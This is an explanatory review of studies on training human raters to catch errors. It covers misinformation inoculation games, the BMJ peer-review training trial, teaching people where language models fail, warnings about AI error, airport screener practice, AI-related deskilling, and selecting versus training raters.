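*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game. It treated every point on the rating scale as a possible threshold, to separate discrimination from response bias. When the true and false headlines were comparable, neither game improved discrimination. Players became more inclined to rate all news as false. A separate experiment, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, also found a change in response bias and little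 or no change in discrimination.

Two older studies did find better discrimination, but *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) gives reasons to doubt both. In one, the researchers invented the false headlines but took the true ones from widely reported news, which many players probably knew already. In the other, 1,002 people in India improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Discrimination then improved by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant. Each set had just two true headlines and six false ones, so the test could have missed a very small effect.

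Defenders of the games have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total. It found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious of news in general. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the effects on discrimination that Seabrooke and colleagues list for Bad News, apart from the Indian study, range from only −0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. An analysis of 37,000 people can detect a small gain that a single experiment would miss, but an employer would barely notice a gain of that size.

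Test design may also cause some of the general suspicion. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that people can become more sceptical when a study contains more false items than true ones. Training raters mostly on flawed examples could have the same effect.

Feedback seems to help. In the first experiment of *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), everyone played the game Bad News, then a random half practised on new headlines. After each headline, they learned whether their rating was right and which technique, if any, the headline used. A week later, the group that practised was better at identifying both misinformation and real news. The final test used headlines shown before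 the game, not the practice headlines, so participants could not have done better just by remembering the feedback.

People who recognise a manipulation technique when asked may still overlook it in ordinary use. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether training carries over to a social media feed and found that it had limited effect (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). Raters who do well in a course may likewise stop looking for errors once they return to routine work.

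### A trial with planted errors

The *BMJ* trial with planted errors is closer to a rater's job. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly divided about 600 of the journal's reviewers into three groups. They invited one group to a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial, sent another a self-teaching package based on the same material, and gave the third no training. Reviewers assessed one flawed paper before the training, another two to three months after it, and a third about six months later.

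| Major errors found, out of 9 | Self-taught | Workshop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, the self-taught group caught 35% of the errors and the untrained group caught 24%. On the third, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 7, and it was no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' first scores and for the number of comparisons. They concluded that short training has only a slight impact.

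A small lasting benefit is still more likely than none. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, which matches the results on the third paper. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90 errors, but Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

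The trial can't rule out that training mainly made reviewers more critical, because it included no sound papers. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this bad, but a general increase in suspicion would also have led to more rejections. Reviewers had to identify specific errors to get credit for them, so suspicion alone would not have raised their scores, but someone who lists more objections is likely to include more of the right ones.

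People also dropped out, and those who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some members of the self-taught group didn't send a second review because they had never used the package. If so, the remaining members were unusually diligent, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much they had learned. About four fifths of those who gave a view after the workshop expected their reviews to improve, as did a similar share of the self-taught group. But in the editors' ratings, neither group's reviews improved by the minimum amount that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to a journal.

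Training may work better for a narrower task. Chauvin et al. (2019) found that early-career researchers who had training and used a special tool were more likely than journals' usual reviewers to detect inadequate reporting of clinical trials. The study doesn't separate the effects of the training and the tool, but it suggests that people can learn to check for a defined set of omissions.

An early attempt to train readers of AI text was less successful. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues gave people brief instructions, examples or comparisons to help them tell human writing from text by GPT-3, an early language model. Even with the best method, participants did only slightly better than chance. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and the task was to recognise an author rather than find a mistake.

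### Teaching people where a model fails

A rater could also learn which kinds of questions an AI system tends to get wrong. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find such patterns and taught them to people, who then answered exam-style questions with help from GPT-3.5. The lessons did not make their answers more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

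They first checked whether there was anything to teach. A useful pattern has to cover many of the model's errors, and the model has to fail often on questions that fit it. For a group of questions, they defined

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

They looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%.

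So the patterns existed, but the software described them badly. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), the descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged at best 3.25 against the known patterns. Showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, averaging up to 4.47.

The earlier study may also have measured the wrong thing, because someone can correctly suspect that the AI will fail on a statistics question and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them Mozannar and colleagues' original patterns, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

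This is weak evidence for a course, because participants saw the same questions both times, with no delay and no untrained group. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The reported accuracy doesn't show whether their judgment improved or they only became more suspicious. Some also applied the lessons to the wrong questions, and their accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on machine-learning questions and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios.

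Even a rater who learned such lessons perfectly would gain little if the model's errors were scattered. GPT-4o had one pattern in school mathematics, and 89% of its errors fell outside it. The patterns also differ between models, so the company would have to revise the course whenever it changed models. Knowing that a model is often wrong about statistics helps a rater choose which answers to check, but doesn't help them find the faulty step.

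### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes much less time than a course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated diagnosis task. Participants decided whether a picture of a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells, which people can do almost perfectly on their own. For the first 60 samples, a supposed AI recommended an answer, which was wrong for ten samples, all of the same kind. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

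In the first experiment, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the misleading samples. The rate was 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who had read neither. The difference between the two wordings was not significant. In the second experiment, the error rate was about 17% with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, and 30% without it.

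The third experiment repeated the second and added people who never received AI advice:

| Errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong | While the AI was on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI advice without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. A simple average of the second and third experiments gives a reduction of about 8 points, which is small compared with the roughly 30 points the misleading advice added.

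Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people stop copying the AI's error once the AI was off. They argue that the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had AI advice, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone doesn't establish the benefit. The second experiment makes it more plausible, since warned participants also made about half as many of these errors after the AI was off.

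The warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, the groups did about equally well on samples where the AI was right. That is encouraging, but participants could see the answer to those samples for themselves. On samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where looking harder could not help, the warning did not significantly reduce their tendency to answer as the AI had on similar samples. Raters often face similar uncertainty when they check work on a subject they don't know well.

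People can also respond to a warning by checking more without deciding better. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with help from an AI dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one.

Participants who had read that such systems make errors opened more of the detailed pages for the first job, about 15 compared with 8 in the control group. They also rated their own decisions more highly. But they chose no more of the right applicants than the control group. They averaged 4.39 out of 5 for each job, while the control group averaged 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it, but they did not check significantly more or choose better.

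One reason may be that the task was too easy to reveal a difference. Another is that some of the extra checking could not have helped, because for the second job the warned group's clearest increase was in time spent on transcripts of applicants' chats with a chatbot, while the dashboard's errors were visible on other pages. A warning would probably work better if it included instructions on where to look.

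### Why airport training is more effective

Airport screeners learn by practising on X-ray images for months or years. A computer shows them a bag, they decide whether it contains a threat, and they immediately find out whether they were right. Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues (2008) found that this training substantially improved detection, even of new objects that resembled those used in training.

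The amount of practice probably explains much of this. A screener who judges an image every ten seconds completes 120 in 20 minutes. Clinicians working at the pace of those in Recchia and colleagues' study would need 58 hours to get through 120 medical questions. The *BMJ* reviewers' self-teaching package contained five exercises.

The misinformation experiments suggest that feedback matters too. In the Good Judgment Project, an hour's reading improved forecasters' accuracy, but they then practised on real questions and learned the outcomes. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial went months between test papers, and the design included no feedback on which errors they had missed.

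Screeners also look for a limited set of objects, because a bomb needs certain parts. Someone who has learned to recognise a detonator can look for one in the next bag. But a false step in a legal argument may have little in common with one in a medical argument. Some of the screeners' improvement may also come only from recognising the stored images.

Raters could get this kind of practice if a company broke the work into small, repetitive checks. For example, a trainee could read one claim and the passage it cites, decide whether the passage supports the claim, and see the answer at once. At a minute each, 100 checks would take less than two hours. Short exercises would be harder to design for errors that a reader can find only by comparing distant parts of a long document, and nobody has yet shown that practice on short checks would help raters find those errors.

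### Loss of skill through AI use

Everyday work with AI may undo some of what raters learn. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, after the AI was turned off, unwarned participants still made errors on 24% of the kind of sample on which it had misled them, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. A session of about 13 minutes made people worse at a task they could already do. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, and the error rate was falling after the advice stopped.

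Clinicians show signs of something similar. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the endoscopists found such growths in a smaller share of their unassisted examinations than before.

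The Polish result fits the idea that people search less carefully when a machine usually searches for them. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the periods. A randomised trial that tested the same doctors without AI at regular intervals would give stronger evidence.

Beginners who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant did worse on a quiz afterwards, and the gap was largest on debugging questions, the part closest to checking AI-written code. People who work without AI have to find the causes of their own errors, so the assistant may have removed some of the most useful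 practice.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who left the coding to it, though people who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial is evidence about learning a new library, not about experienced programmers losing an old skill.

An employer could watch for such losses by regularly giving raters a few items with known errors and no AI help. If scores fell, it could have raters do some of their ordinary work without AI. That would take more time, and researchers have not established how much unaided practice raters need to keep their skill.

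### Training compared with selection

The *BMJ* trial allows a rough comparison of training and selection, because the spread of reviewers' scores before training gives an estimate of what selection could have achieved. The selection figures use the earlier estimates of a 16-point standard deviation in true catch rates and a reliability of 0.55.

| Method | Expected gain in catch rate |
|---|---|
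| Workshop, second paper | 9 points |
| Workshop, third paper | 5 points |
| Self-teaching package, second paper | 11 points |
| Self-teaching package, third paper | 7 points |
| Keeping the top half of reviewers on one test paper | 9 points |
| Keeping the top tenth of reviewers on one test paper | 20 points |

Selecting reviewers works much better than training them if an employer can reject nine in ten applicants. If it has to hire half of them, a short course works about as well as selection at first, though the benefit of the course seems to shrink. Some of the gain from selection would shrink too, because a reviewer's score partly reflects how much time they had the week they were tested. Neither estimate accounts for false alarms.

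An employer can both select skilled raters and train them. In Gray and colleagues' experiment with AI-generated faces, trained super-recognisers did better than both untrained super-recognisers and trained controls, though the researchers did not assign people to training at random. An employer could run a better test on its own raters by measuring everyone's d', training a random half, and comparing the two halves on new items a few months later. This would show whether the training helped, and whether the best raters gained as much as the others.
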